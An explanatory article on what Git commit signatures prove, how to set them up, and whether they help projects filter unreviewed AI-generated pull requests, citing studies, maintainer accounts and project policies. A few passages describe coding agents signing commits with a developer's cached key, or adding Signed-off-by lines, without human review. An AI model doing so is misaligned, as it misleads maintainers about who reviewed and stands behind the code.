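# Using cryptographic signatures to detect unverified or machine-generated contributions to software repositories

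## What a digital signature on a contribution proves

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. Most keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records a change, a message and the names of the people behind it. People can now use AI systems to write code with very little effort, and projects receive growing numbers of low-quality submissions produced this way. Some maintainers, who review contributions and decide what enters a project, hope that digital signatures can help keep these out. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a piece of content with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

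Suppose a pull request arrives from an account the maintainer doesn't recognize. A pull request is a request, on a hosting platform such as GitHub, for a project to take in one or more commits. This one contains a single commit with the message "Fix off-by-one error in date parser" and the author name Dana Okafor. The change looks reasonable, but the maintainer wants to know who made it before spending an hour on it. The contributor didn't need the project's permission to open the request. As GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork* describes, a contributor copies the project into a personal account, uploads the change to that copy (the "fork"), and opens the request from there.

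### Author, committer and pusher

Dana's commit involves three roles. The author changed the files, the committer bundled the changes into a commit, and the pusher uploaded the commit to the platform. Often one person does all three, but plenty of honest work splits them up, so a mismatch between the names is not evidence of fraud. Linux kernel developers send their changes by email, and one of a few people with the right to do so turns the email into a commit. At JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, a bot commits and pushes what the staff write. In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues examined 437,211 commits that accounts had pushed to 7,546 GitHub repositories between April and July 2024. Author, committer and pusher all led to the same account in only 30.1% of them.

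A match is not evidence of honesty either, because Git takes the author and committer names from settings on the contributor's own computer. According to the manual page for the commit command, Git looks first at environment variables, then at the user's configuration, and finally at what the operating system supplies. The `--author` option overrides the author for a single commit, and `--date` overrides the author date. The name "has no effect on authentication", according to the manual. Git strips angle brackets and line breaks from it but accepts anything else, so Dana could have entered "Linus Torvalds".

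GitHub nevertheless bases its display on this text. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, the site links a commit to an account by matching the email address in the commit against the addresses on file. GitHub gives its reason in *Ineligible submissions*, a list of the security reports for which it pays no reward. One push may contain commits by many people, and it would be wrong to credit them all to the person who pushed. That is a fair reason, but the method allows impersonation. A researcher on the Holtgrave team pushed a commit under the email address of Dependabot, GitHub's own bot for updating dependencies, and the site displayed it just like a genuine Dependabot commit.

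The pusher's identity is more reliable, because GitHub requires users to log in before they can push to a repository. The log described in GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* ties each push to an authenticated user. GitHub keeps this record separately from the commit, so a copy of the repository includes the author and committer lines but not the pusher. Holtgrave and colleagues needed the pusher's name for their measurements and had to collect it from an interface that went back only 90 days and 300 events per project. A login also identifies only an account, so when the account is new, as Dana's is, the maintainer learns little about who controls it or whether a person made the push.

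### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature lets a contributor include in the commit itself something that nobody else can forge. Signing starts with a hash function, which turns content of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the official US specification, calls this value a "message digest". The same content always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, there is no practical way to find two different contents with the same digest.

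A signature also requires a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign, the signer's software computes the digest of the content and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, the recipient's software recomputes the digest and tests it against the signature with the public key.

Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. If the digest of the content is 8, the signer raises 8 to the 27th power and divides by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature. A checker who knows only the public key raises 2 to the 3rd power and gets 8, which matches the digest. If someone has altered the content so that its digest is 9, the 8 does not match and the check fails.

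The scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key, 27, from the public numbers 55 and 3. That is easy here, because 55 is 5 × 11 and the private key can be calculated from those two factors. Current RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no practical method of factoring them is publicly known. Every signature scheme depends on an assumption of this kind, and such assumptions can fail. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but the newer "post-quantum" standards are not affected. A signature also proves nothing once the private key leaks.

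### What a Git signature covers

Git stores Dana's commit as a few lines of text, roughly like this (real IDs are 40 characters long or more):

```
tree 3f9c21…
parent a71e08…
author Dana Okafor <dana@example.org> 1796121000 +0000
committer Dana Okafor <dana@example.org> 1796121000 +0000

Fix off-by-one error in date parser
```

The long numbers are times in seconds since 1970. When Dana asks for a signature, Git passes exactly this text to a signing program, which may use PGP, SSH or X.509 keys. Git then adds the signature to the commit under a `gpgsig` header, as the examples on the Git manual's signature formats page show. The signature therefore covers the whole commit except itself.

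The signed text is short, but it covers every file in the project and all the earlier commits. An ID in Git is a hash of an object's type and contents, and the `tree` line holds the ID of the project's top directory. According to Git's description of its data model, a directory's contents are a list of its files and subdirectories, each with its own ID. Changing one letter in a file changes that file's ID, then the ID of the directory that lists it, and so on up to the `tree` line, so the signature no longer matches. The `parent` line covers the history in the same way, because it holds the ID of the previous commit, which contains the ID of the one before.

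Dana's signature therefore covers the state of every file in the project, including the thousands that Dana never opened. Git does not store the difference between one commit and the next, but computes it when someone asks to see it. The signature fixes which version Dana started from and which version resulted, but it does not mean that Dana vouches for the whole project.

A commit signature does not cover the pull request's title, description or discussion, which are stored on the platform, not in the commit. It also belongs to one exact commit. If somebody rebases Dana's change, a routine operation that replays it on top of newer code, the `parent` line changes and Git creates a new commit without the old signature. Converting the commit into an emailed patch also loses the signature. For these reasons, most Linux kernel developers don't bother to sign their commits, according to Ryabitsev's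 *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*. The guide still recommends signing for anyone who keeps a public copy of their work, because signatures help if someone later has to trace where code came from.

Ginesin (2026) showed in *Git Hash Chain Malleability* that anyone can take a signed commit and, without the private key, create a second commit with the same content and a valid signature but a different commit ID. The signature therefore fixes the commit's content but does not make its ID unique.

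### Four questions

A maintainer looking at a signed commit may want to know any of the following, and it pays to keep them apart.

1. Has the content changed since someone signed it?
2. Which key signed it?
3. Who controls that key?
4. Who or what composed the content?

A maintainer's computer can verify mathematically which key signed a commit and whether the content has changed since, using only the commit and the public key.

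A valid signature does not by itself prove who controls the key, because anybody can generate a key and attach any name to it. In the Git manual's example, the checking program reports a "Good signature" from Eris Discordia and then adds, "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner." NIST's *Digital Signatures* says that a signature gives assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information", but this assumes that the checker already knows whose public key it is.

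The link between a signing key and a person has to be established by evidence outside the signature. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, treats the author line as only a claim and looks for outside links, such as an SSH key that the person has registered on a GitHub account. Even then, a key may not correspond to one person. In a collection of 5.9 billion commits, Mockus found one key that had signed commits under more than 30 million different author names. It belongs to GitHub, which signs the commits that people make through its website.

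The calculation that verifies a signature uses no information about who or what composed the content. The signature covers the author line, but only protects it from later alteration. If Dana types a false name there and signs, the signature is still valid. Similarly, GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* says that when one person signs a commit that lists another as its author, the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

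Signatures are good at protecting people whom a project already knows. Ryabitsev describes a case in which malicious code turns up in the kernel and the author line names a developer who had nothing to do with it. If that developer always signs, and colleagues have the right public key, they can spot the forgery because it lacks a valid signature. GitHub also suggests signing to users who worry about impersonation. This does little for the maintainer with the date parser, because Dana and Dana's key are both new to the project.

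### Signature, sign-off and marker

Two other kinds of line turn up in commits and are easy to mistake for signatures.

| Kind | Example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | `gpgsig -----BEGIN PGP SIGNATURE-----` and a block of characters | The result of a calculation with a private key |
| Sign-off | `Signed-off-by: Dana Okafor <dana@example.org>` | A typed statement, usually that the contributor has the right to submit the code |
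| Marker | `Co-Authored-By: Example Agent <agent@example.com>` | A typed, removable sign that an AI system took part |

Sign-offs and signatures are easy to confuse because Git adds a sign-off with `git commit -s` and a signature with `git commit -S`. What a sign-off means depends on the project. The Linux kernel and Git itself use the Developer Certificate of Origin, under which the contributor certifies the right to submit the work under the project's licence. A user can set Git to sign every commit automatically, but no setting adds sign-offs by default, and Git's manual rules out ever having one, presumably because a legal statement added automatically would mean little.

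Sign-offs and markers are both ordinary text in the commit message. Git's `--trailer` option can add such a line under any name, and the contributor can delete it before committing. If Dana signs a commit whose message contains a marker, the signature covers the marker along with the rest of the commit, so removing the marker would invalidate the signature. But Dana could have left the marker out before signing, and anyone else can copy the change into a new commit without it.

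### Signing code that a machine wrote

Suppose a contributor named Dana asks a chatbot to fix the date parser, pastes the forty lines it returns into the file, and commits the result with `-S`. Suppose also that the maintainer has met Dana and copied down the public key in person. When the maintainer runs `git verify-commit`, the check passes because the content is what Dana signed and the key is Dana's. Nothing in the signed commit is false, even though a chatbot wrote the code. The date is right, the message describes the fix, and the author line is accurate in Git's sense, where the author is whoever changed the files, which Dana did by pasting.

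If Dana had typed the same forty lines by hand and committed them in the same second, the file would contain the same bytes, so it and every directory above it would have the same IDs. Git would also pass identical text to the signing program. No check that works from the commit alone can distinguish the two cases, even with a longer key or a stricter verification rule. In practice, Dana's own code would probably look different from the chatbot's, but a maintainer who relies on that difference is judging the style of the code, which doesn't require a signature.

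Dana may not have been present when the commit was signed. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that edits files, runs tests and makes commits with little human input, can run the same command on Dana's computer. If Dana has switched on automatic signing, the agent doesn't need to request a signature. The program that protects PGP keys asks for a passphrase but then remembers it, by default for ten minutes after the last use and at most thirty minutes in total, according to Ryabitsev. During that time, all the agent's commits can carry Dana's valid signature, even if Dana has looked at none of them.

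## Deciding what the check should keep out

What the maintainer wants to keep out determines whether it matters that an agent signed with Dana's key. Some projects refuse all code from AI systems. Others accept it but want a person to have read it first, and many would settle for fewer bad pull requests from any source. Signatures are far more useful for some of these aims than for others, so it makes sense to choose an aim before changing any settings.

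### How much arrives

Maintainers call low-value generated submissions "slop". To count them, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, long-running GitHub repositories for every pull request whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term such as "ai spam". Maintainers often rename or label a pull request when they reject it for this reason, so the search relies on their judgment of what counts as slop, not the researchers'. One of the researchers reviewed all 1,959 results and removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786.

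The earliest dates from July 2024, and there were hardly any for more than a year after that. There were 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May 2026. June and July were only slightly lower than May. The data stop at the end of July, so later months may be higher.

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, and the typical rejected one stayed open for about six hours. The low merge rate follows almost automatically from how the researchers built the sample, because a maintainer who has just renamed a pull request "AI slop" is very unlikely to merge it. The rate therefore applies only to pull requests that maintainers had already labeled this way, not to AI-written pull requests in general.

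Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Transformers, Hugging Face's AI library, had 454 and Click, a Python library, had 291, which together make up about 42% of the total. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound, since many maintainers surely close bad pull requests without labelling them.

A Linux Foundation survey gives a much larger number. Its 234 respondents, a mix of contributors and maintainers, estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Respondents from projects with more than 50 contributors said close to a third. Maintainers of those projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality. The shares are respondents' impressions of their own queues, and frustrated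 people may have been more likely to respond. The survey and the GitHub count measure different things, so neither refutes the other.

The respondents' estimates covered pull requests that were low quality *or* AI-generated. Those are two different groups, and a check that catches one may not catch the other.

### Machine-generated and low-quality are different targets

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the SwiftTerm library for building terminal programs, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the project's pull requests involve AI. The early AI patches de Icaza saw, mostly in other people's copies of the code, covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. They have improved over the last year, and most are now roughly right, though the first version often still needs work. Many now come from users who ran into a real bug and would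 once have filed a complaint and waited. A ban on machine-generated code would keep out most of SwiftTerm's incoming work.

A similar change happened with AI-assisted security reports to curl, a widely used data transfer tool. According to Zorz, project lead Daniel Stenberg described curl as overwhelmed by AI slop in 2025. By April 2026 he was saying that the slop had stopped and that good reports were increasing, "almost all done with the help of AI".

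Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Over the same period, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some had submitted more than 500. Lamb concludes that short prompts to coding agents produced most of the new pull requests, probably with little or no human review.

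Lamb's complaint is mainly about effort. Opening a pull request used to take hours, so a request was evidence that somebody cared about the project, and reviewers put in effort in return. Now a person can produce a dozen in less time than it takes to review one. Much of the AI-generated code that Lamb sees is technically correct but unwanted, because it solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. Lamb adds that pull requests written entirely by humans often have the same faults.

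Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many people who submit fixes for projects they don't use want to improve their GitHub profiles, which recruiters and hiring managers read. That is a maintainer's guess about motives, but it would explain why patches arrive for problems that no user has reported.

The SwiftTerm and DataFusion maintainers' accounts fit together fairly well, though they cover only two projects and neither maintainer measured quality systematically. Patches seem to be useful when a person needed the change and can discuss it, and a burden when an agent went looking for something to fix. A maintainer can't tell which kind a patch is just from knowing that AI wrote it.

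The reasons that maintainers gave in the GitHub study point the same way. Raskin and colleagues read the discussions and sorted the reasons into categories, sometimes several for one pull request. These were the most common ones from maintainers:

| Reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| No reason stated | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
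| Change was pointless | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| The author's profile, such as a new account with many requests | 82 |
| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 |
| No evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 |

Excluding cases without a reason, the full list contains 1,161 reasons, and only 274 of them are about the use of AI as such. The others would apply equally well to a careless human. Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may prefer to give a respectable reason when they are really acting on a hunch, so the true share of reasons about AI use could be higher. None of the categories is a missing or invalid signature.

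Contributors' own accounts of AI use didn't help much either. Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed it when they opened the pull request, and another 1.6% did so once a maintainer asked. Some of the remaining 84.5% may have used no AI, and people have little reason to mention it when a project has no disclosure rule. Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, so a rule requiring only such a link wouldn't have stopped them.

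### Ban it, ask about it, or ignore it

Most projects have no written rule on AI contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most popular GitHub repositories and found 118 with an AI policy. Of these, 60 welcome AI-assisted work, 32 permit it and 26 discourage or forbid it. The researchers count 60 that require disclosure and 88 that require a human to oversee the contribution. The disclosure count is a little generous, since one of their examples, from the Electron project, only encourages it ("we encourage disclosure"). Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, reports that 35% of projects in the Linux Foundation survey have a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and Zorz reports that one in ten bans them.

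Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the policies of 67 prominent projects and communities, along with the discussions behind them, and sorted the policies by their reasoning. Fourteen treat AI-written input as something that should not enter the project. Forty accept it under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. Thirteen hold everyone to the same standard, largely regardless of the tool used. The researchers found many of these projects by following links from one policy to another, so the proportions describe their collection and not open source as a whole. The two people sorting the policies disagreed most often about whether a policy set special conditions or a common standard.

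The strongest case for banning machine-generated code is legal. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, declines any contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Its developers argue that the copyright and licence status of such output is legally unsettled. The operating system NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", and nobody may commit it without written approval from the project's core team. On this view, even a perfect fix could cause trouble for everyone who distributes the software if its ownership is doubtful.

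Other bans are meant to save maintainers' time. The developers of Immich, a photo storage program, ask people not to open pull requests generated with a language model because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. This is a weaker reason for a complete ban, because it depends on the quality of the code, which changes. A complete ban also turns away people like de Icaza, who offered the game engine Godot a small fix already tested in production and disclosed the use of AI. Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. De Icaza's team has 60 to 80 such improvements and keeps them in its own copy.

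QEMU's wording depends on what its maintainers believe. That is a candid standard, since a maintainer who suspects AI use can rarely prove it.

Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use mostly want to know how closely to review a patch. The developers of GitHub's Spec Kit tell contributors that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". This seems sensible, but it only works if people answer honestly, and an honest answer can bring extra suspicion or outright rejection. De Icaza's experience with Godot is an example of why other contributors might not disclose.

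The Linux kernel's developers tried disclosure in 2026 and have largely given it up. An early version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, naming the AI tool and model version. In July the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming products gave their makers free advertising and reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, forwarded the proposal for comment and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches.

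Developers on the Linux kernel mailing list argued that month about whether the line was useful. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted it as a "signal" so that he would know, when reviewing a patch, that a language model had been involved. He held contributors responsible if they lied about it. Another developer replied that nobody could enforce the rule, because an author can deny using AI even when a submission has all the signs of it, and "there is no definite proof". The rule therefore penalises the people who comply. A third thought that lying would eventually hurt the people who did it, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers would start demanding more of them.

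Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that by October about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had the line, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others left the line out on purpose. Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the line, and Kroah-Hartman, who had defended it in July, agreed. The current kernel documentation no longer asks for it.

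Maintainers would still like to know how a patch was made. They now suggest explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). *Corporate Linux* objects to the change because US copyright doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, so the kernel's licence may become harder to enforce if nobody records which parts a machine wrote. Courts haven't settled this. Moving the information to the cover letter also means that commit signatures don't cover it, since a cover letter is not part of any commit.

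Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, would rather not regulate tools at all. In the October discussion he argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. Several projects take the same position. Under curl's policy, duties about licensing and quality apply "independent if AI is used or not". ClickHouse, a database project, tells contributors that they needn't mention AI, which it compares to an IDE, an operating system or a keyboard. With this approach nobody has to guess how the code was written, but somebody still has to read it to see whether it meets the standard, and DataFusion's maintainers no longer have time for that.

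Ghostty, a terminal program, quickly tightened its rules on AI-generated contributions. RedMonk, a firm that analyses the software industry, reports that Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025. By late January 2026 he was accepting AI-generated work only from maintainers or for issues that the project had already accepted. Many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day, and the new rule restricts unsolicited AI-generated changes from outsiders.

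### Who may sign off

The kernel has dropped its disclosure line, but its documentation still has the rule that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add the sign-off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must leave the result to that person and never send anything itself.

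This rule makes clear who is answerable for good and bad code alike, so the maintainer has someone to hold to account if the code causes a problem. But the maintainer can't verify from the commit that the rule was followed, because an agent can add the line as easily as Dana can. The maintainer has to ask for evidence that the person read the code.

### Four requirements

Between them, the policies demand four things. A project may adopt one or several.

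- **A known key holder.** Every commit carries a signature from a key that the project has linked to somebody it knows.
- **An accountable human.** A named person has read the change, can explain it and will deal with the consequences.
- **Declared AI use.** The contributor states whether an AI system wrote any of the change.
- **No AI use.** No AI system wrote any of it.

For each one, the maintainer should ask what evidence could show that a contributor has broken the rule.

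| Requirement | Evidence of a breach | Does a signature supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A known key holder | The commit has no signature, the signature fails, or the key is not on the project's list | Yes, if the project keeps a reliable list |
| An accountable human | No sign-off; no answer to review questions; an explanation that doesn't match the code | No, though it shows whose key to ask about |
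| Declared AI use | No declaration; a marker, a leftover chatbot message or an admission that contradicts the declaration | No, but it protects a declaration inside the commit from later changes |
| No AI use | A marker, a leftover chatbot message or an admission | No |

Only the first requirement is about signatures, but it would also exclude a good deal of slop. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, and at least half of those accounts submitted only one of them. A project that accepts only commits signed with known keys would exclude most such accounts, but it would also exclude Dana. If the project makes an exception for first-time contributors, most of the slop can get in too. A later section covers vouching by existing members and limits on open pull requests, which are attempts to soften this tradeoff.

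For the two requirements about AI use, a commit can contain proof that AI was involved, such as a chatbot's closing remark that the contributor forgot to delete, but nothing in it can prove that AI wasn't. In the GitHub study, maintainers cited a trace left by an AI tool only 7 times, and a general impression that something looked AI-generated 117 times. Automatic detectors are meant to replace that impression with a measurement, but their results are mixed, as the section on commits with no record of origin explains. Without a reliable detector, a ban mostly catches people who are honest or careless.

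Whether a human is accountable for a contribution is harder to check automatically but easier for a maintainer to judge. A maintainer can ask why the loop in the date parser now stops one step earlier, and see whether the answer makes sense. Lamb did roughly this with one pull request, asking its author to read the code comments and rewrite them in their own words. After a few rounds, the pull request had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. An author could paste the question into a chatbot and send back whatever it returned, and de Icaza has met contributors who do that. But a correct answer is useful to the project wherever it came from, and if the author can't give one, that is a good reason to close the request.

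### A rule that people can check

Hora and Robbes found that many policies ask for disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". Two honest contributors could read those words and reach opposite conclusions about the same forty lines. A rule works better if the contributor can tell whether it applies, and the maintainer can tell whether the contributor followed it. For a project that accepts AI-written code, it could read like this:

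> Sign every commit with a key on the project's key list. If yours is not there, open an issue describing the problem you want to fix, and a maintainer will decide whether to add your key. End every commit message with a `Signed-off-by` line in the name of the person responsible for the change. Include an `AI-use` line in every commit message. Write `AI-use: none` if no AI system wrote any line of the commit. Otherwise list what it wrote, for example `AI-use: code, tests`. Code completion counts. Be ready to explain any line. We will close the pull request if you have not answered a maintainer's question within 14 days, or if your answer does not match what the code does. We will also close a pull request that declares `AI-use: none` but contains a marker or message left by an AI tool.

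A script can check the first item, confirm that the lines in the second and third exist, and search for known markers under the fifth. A maintainer needs to check only the fourth, after the script has removed every contribution that didn't follow the instructions.

The declaration belongs in the commit message so the signature covers it. If somebody later finds that a chatbot wrote a commit marked `AI-use: none`, the contributor can't claim that a maintainer altered the line. The contributor could still say that an agent typed it, which might be true if automatic signing was on. The second item deals with that excuse by making the named person responsible for the whole commit, including the declaration.

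A project that wants to ban AI use can make `AI-use: none` the only permitted answer in the third item and delete the rest. The script will then reject contributions from anyone who admits to using AI. Contributors who used it and hide it will pass, but they will have signed a false statement with a key on the project's list, and the project can remove that key if it finds out.

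## Signing commits and checking the signatures

For most contributors the easiest way to sign uses SSH, the protocol that developers use to log in to remote machines and often to push code. Git has accepted SSH keys for signing since version 2.34, as Mockus notes. Starting from nothing, Dana needs four commands:

```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519 -C "dana@example.org"
git config --global gpg.format ssh
git config --global user.signingKey ~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub
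git commit -S -m "Fix off-by-one error in date parser"
```

The first command creates a key pair, with the private key in the file `id_ed25519` and the public key in `id_ed25519.pub`. Ed25519 is the signature method. The program offers to encrypt the private key with a passphrase, and Dana should accept. The next two commands set the signature format and the signing key. The format setting is called `gpg.format` because PGP was the first format Git supported. The last command makes a signed commit.

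Dana then publishes the public key in two places. GitHub keeps login keys and signing keys on separate lists, so Dana has to upload the key as a signing key even if GitHub already has it for logging in. The project also needs the key for its own list, which in Git is an "allowed signers" file with one line per key:

```
dana@example.org namespaces="git" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3NzaC1lZDI1…
```

The maintainer enters the file's location under `gpg.ssh.allowedSignersFile` and runs `git verify-commit` on Dana's commit. If everything is in order, the output is:

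```
Good "git" signature for dana@example.org with ED25519 key SHA256:Xk3v…
```

The list of trusted keys can be stored in the repository, but the check must read the copy on the main branch. Otherwise a contributor could add a new key to the list and a commit signed with that key in the same pull request, and the commit would pass.

### What the checker recomputes

The command `git cat-file commit HEAD` prints the latest commit as Git stores it. With a signature, Dana's looks like this:

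```
tree 3f9c21…
parent a71e08…
author Dana Okafor <dana@example.org> 1796121000 +0000
committer Dana Okafor <dana@example.org> 1796121000 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lHAAAAAQ…
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix off-by-one error in date parser
```

The signature sits between the committer line and the blank line before the commit message. Each line after the first starts with a space, which marks it as a continuation of the header. The maintainer's computer checks the signature as follows.

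1. Git cuts out the `gpgsig` header, which leaves exactly the text that Dana signed.
2. Git passes the text and the signature to `ssh-keygen`, which reads Dana's public key out of the signature and looks for it on the project's list.
3. `ssh-keygen` computes the digest of the text and combines it with the word "git".
4. It tests the result against the signature, using the public key.

The word "git" is there because people use SSH keys for several jobs. Without it, someone who got Dana to sign an ordinary file could try to pass that signature off as a commit signature.

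Git checks the project's files separately from these steps, by recomputing the ID of every object it receives during a download.

### PGP, SSH and X.509 keys

PGP is much older than SSH signing, and Mockus found that 98.96% of signed commits used PGP, while 1.02% used SSH and 0.02% used X.509 formats. The PGP share overstates how many people chose PGP, because GitHub uses a PGP key to sign commits made on its website.

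A PGP key is usually a bundle of several keys. One of them, which Ryabitsev calls the Certify key, is used to add or revoke the others and change their expiry dates. GnuPG, the most common PGP program, uses the same key for certifying and signing by default. Ryabitsev's guide recommends creating a separate signing key, then moving the Certify key off the computer onto an encrypted drive and keeping a printout somewhere safe, such as a bank vault. If the owner loses the signing key, they can use the Certify key to revoke it and create another under the same identity. If they lose the Certify key and have no backup, they have to start again with a new key that nobody knows.

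The Certify key expires after two years by default. Dana can extend the expiry date with one command, but other people see the new date only after Dana republishes the key and they download it.

A PGP signature contains the ID of the signing key, not the key itself, so the maintainer has to get the public key from somewhere else. Dana can send it, or the maintainer can download it from Dana's GitHub account or a key server. GnuPG can also look for it at a standard web address on the domain of Dana's email. kernel.org publishes the keys of all its account holders this way.

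Choosing which version of GnuPG to run has become harder for maintainers than it should be. Ryabitsev's guide calls for version 2.4 or later, but FOSS Force's *GnuPG 2.5.21 Released With Kyber Support* reports that GnuPG's developers have since stopped maintaining 2.4. A separate project, FreePG, still copies bug fixes back to 2.4. It considers 2.5 experimental, mainly because that version uses algorithms outside the OpenPGP standard by default, according to Gallagher (2026), in *GnuPG 2.4.9-freepg-1 has been released*.

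Security researchers have also found vulnerabilities in GnuPG. MRMCD's *The gpg.fail aftermath* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a flaw that makes it easy to fake a PGP signature if the recipient opens the message carelessly. The speaker reported this flaw and several others in late 2025, and says a good portion of them still have no fix. In an online discussion of how Linux developers could move away from PGP, a developer who posts as Foxboron pointed out that simpler tools such as SSH signatures have no built-in way to connect a key to an identity or to distribute keys. The kernel guide's author replied that kernel.org planned to start accepting SSH keys, and hoped to have a way to stop depending on PGP by mid-2026. The published guide still tells developers to use PGP.

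An SSH key carries no name or expiry date. The signature includes the public key, so the maintainer doesn't have to look for it, but only the project's list connects that key to Dana. The list can also give the dates between which a key is valid. Git compares them with the committer date, which the committer's computer supplies, so somebody with an expired key can backdate a commit to pass the check. For new pull requests, it is safer to compare the dates with the day the request arrived.

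If Dana loses an SSH key, there is no Certify key to sign its replacement. Dana asks the project to list a new key, and the maintainer has to work out whether the request comes from Dana.

Both kinds of key can live on a small USB device that signs without releasing the private key. Ryabitsev recommends this mainly against theft. It can also stop a coding agent from signing unnoticed, because keys made with `ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk` by default require a touch on the device for every signature. Dana then has to be present for each signature, but can still sign a commit without reading it.

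X.509 certificates work like the ones that identify websites. An organisation, usually Dana's employer, issues and signs a certificate that links a public key to Dana. The checker needs only the organisation's certificate to verify every employee's signatures. When a certificate expires or Dana loses the key, the employer issues another. This suits companies that already run such a system, but a volunteer with a fix for the date parser usually has no employer to vouch for them.

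### Keyless signing with gitsign

Gitsign, a tool from the Sigstore project, lets developers sign commits without having to look after a key. Dana installs it and sets it as Git's program for X.509 signatures, so Git uses it for the next signed commit.

1. Gitsign creates a key pair in the computer's memory.
2. A browser window opens, and Dana logs in with an existing account from GitHub, Google or Microsoft.
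3. Sigstore's certificate service checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to Dana's email address for ten minutes.
4. Gitsign signs the commit and adds the certificate to the signature.
5. Gitsign records the signing in a public log, and throws the private key away.

"Keyless" signing does use a key, but the key exists for only a few moments, so Dana has nothing to back up or renew. Dana must protect the login, because anybody who controls that account can sign as Dana.

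When a maintainer checks the commit a year later, the certificate has long since expired, but the check still passes if the log shows that the commit was signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The maintainer also has to specify the expected signer's email address and login service, because anyone with an account can get a valid certificate and would pass a check that accepts any identity.

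The log is useful only if its operator can't change old entries without being noticed. Sigstore stores it as a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, is left, then signs the root. To prove that Dana's entry is in a log with eight entries, the operator sends the hash paired with Dana's entry and one more from each of the two levels above, three in all. The maintainer combines these in order with the hash of Dana's entry and checks whether the result matches the signed root. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30. Changing any old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could show that the new log isn't just the old one with entries added.

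Dana can also search the log for certificates that somebody else obtained under Dana's address. An ordinary stolen key leaves no such trace. The log reduces Dana's privacy, however, because it keeps Dana's email address public permanently. GitHub has long labelled commits signed with gitsign as "Unverified" because it does not trust Sigstore as a certificate issuer, so a project that accepts these commits has to run its own check.

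An automated job can use gitsign too. A job on GitHub's servers can request a certificate in its own name, so the signature identifies the job rather than a person. This is more accurate than having a bot sign with Dana's key.

| Method | What Dana must keep safe | How the maintainer finds the key | When it expires or Dana loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Certify key, signing key and their passphrase | From Dana, a key server or a website, by the ID in the signature | Dana extends the date, or replaces the signing key with the Certify key |
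| SSH | One private key and its passphrase | It is in the signature; the project's list gives the name | Dana makes a new key and the project lists it |
| X.509 | One private key | The signature includes a certificate that leads back to its issuer | The issuer provides a new certificate |
| Gitsign | A login | The signature includes a certificate with an email address | Each certificate lasts ten minutes; Dana recovers the login like any other |

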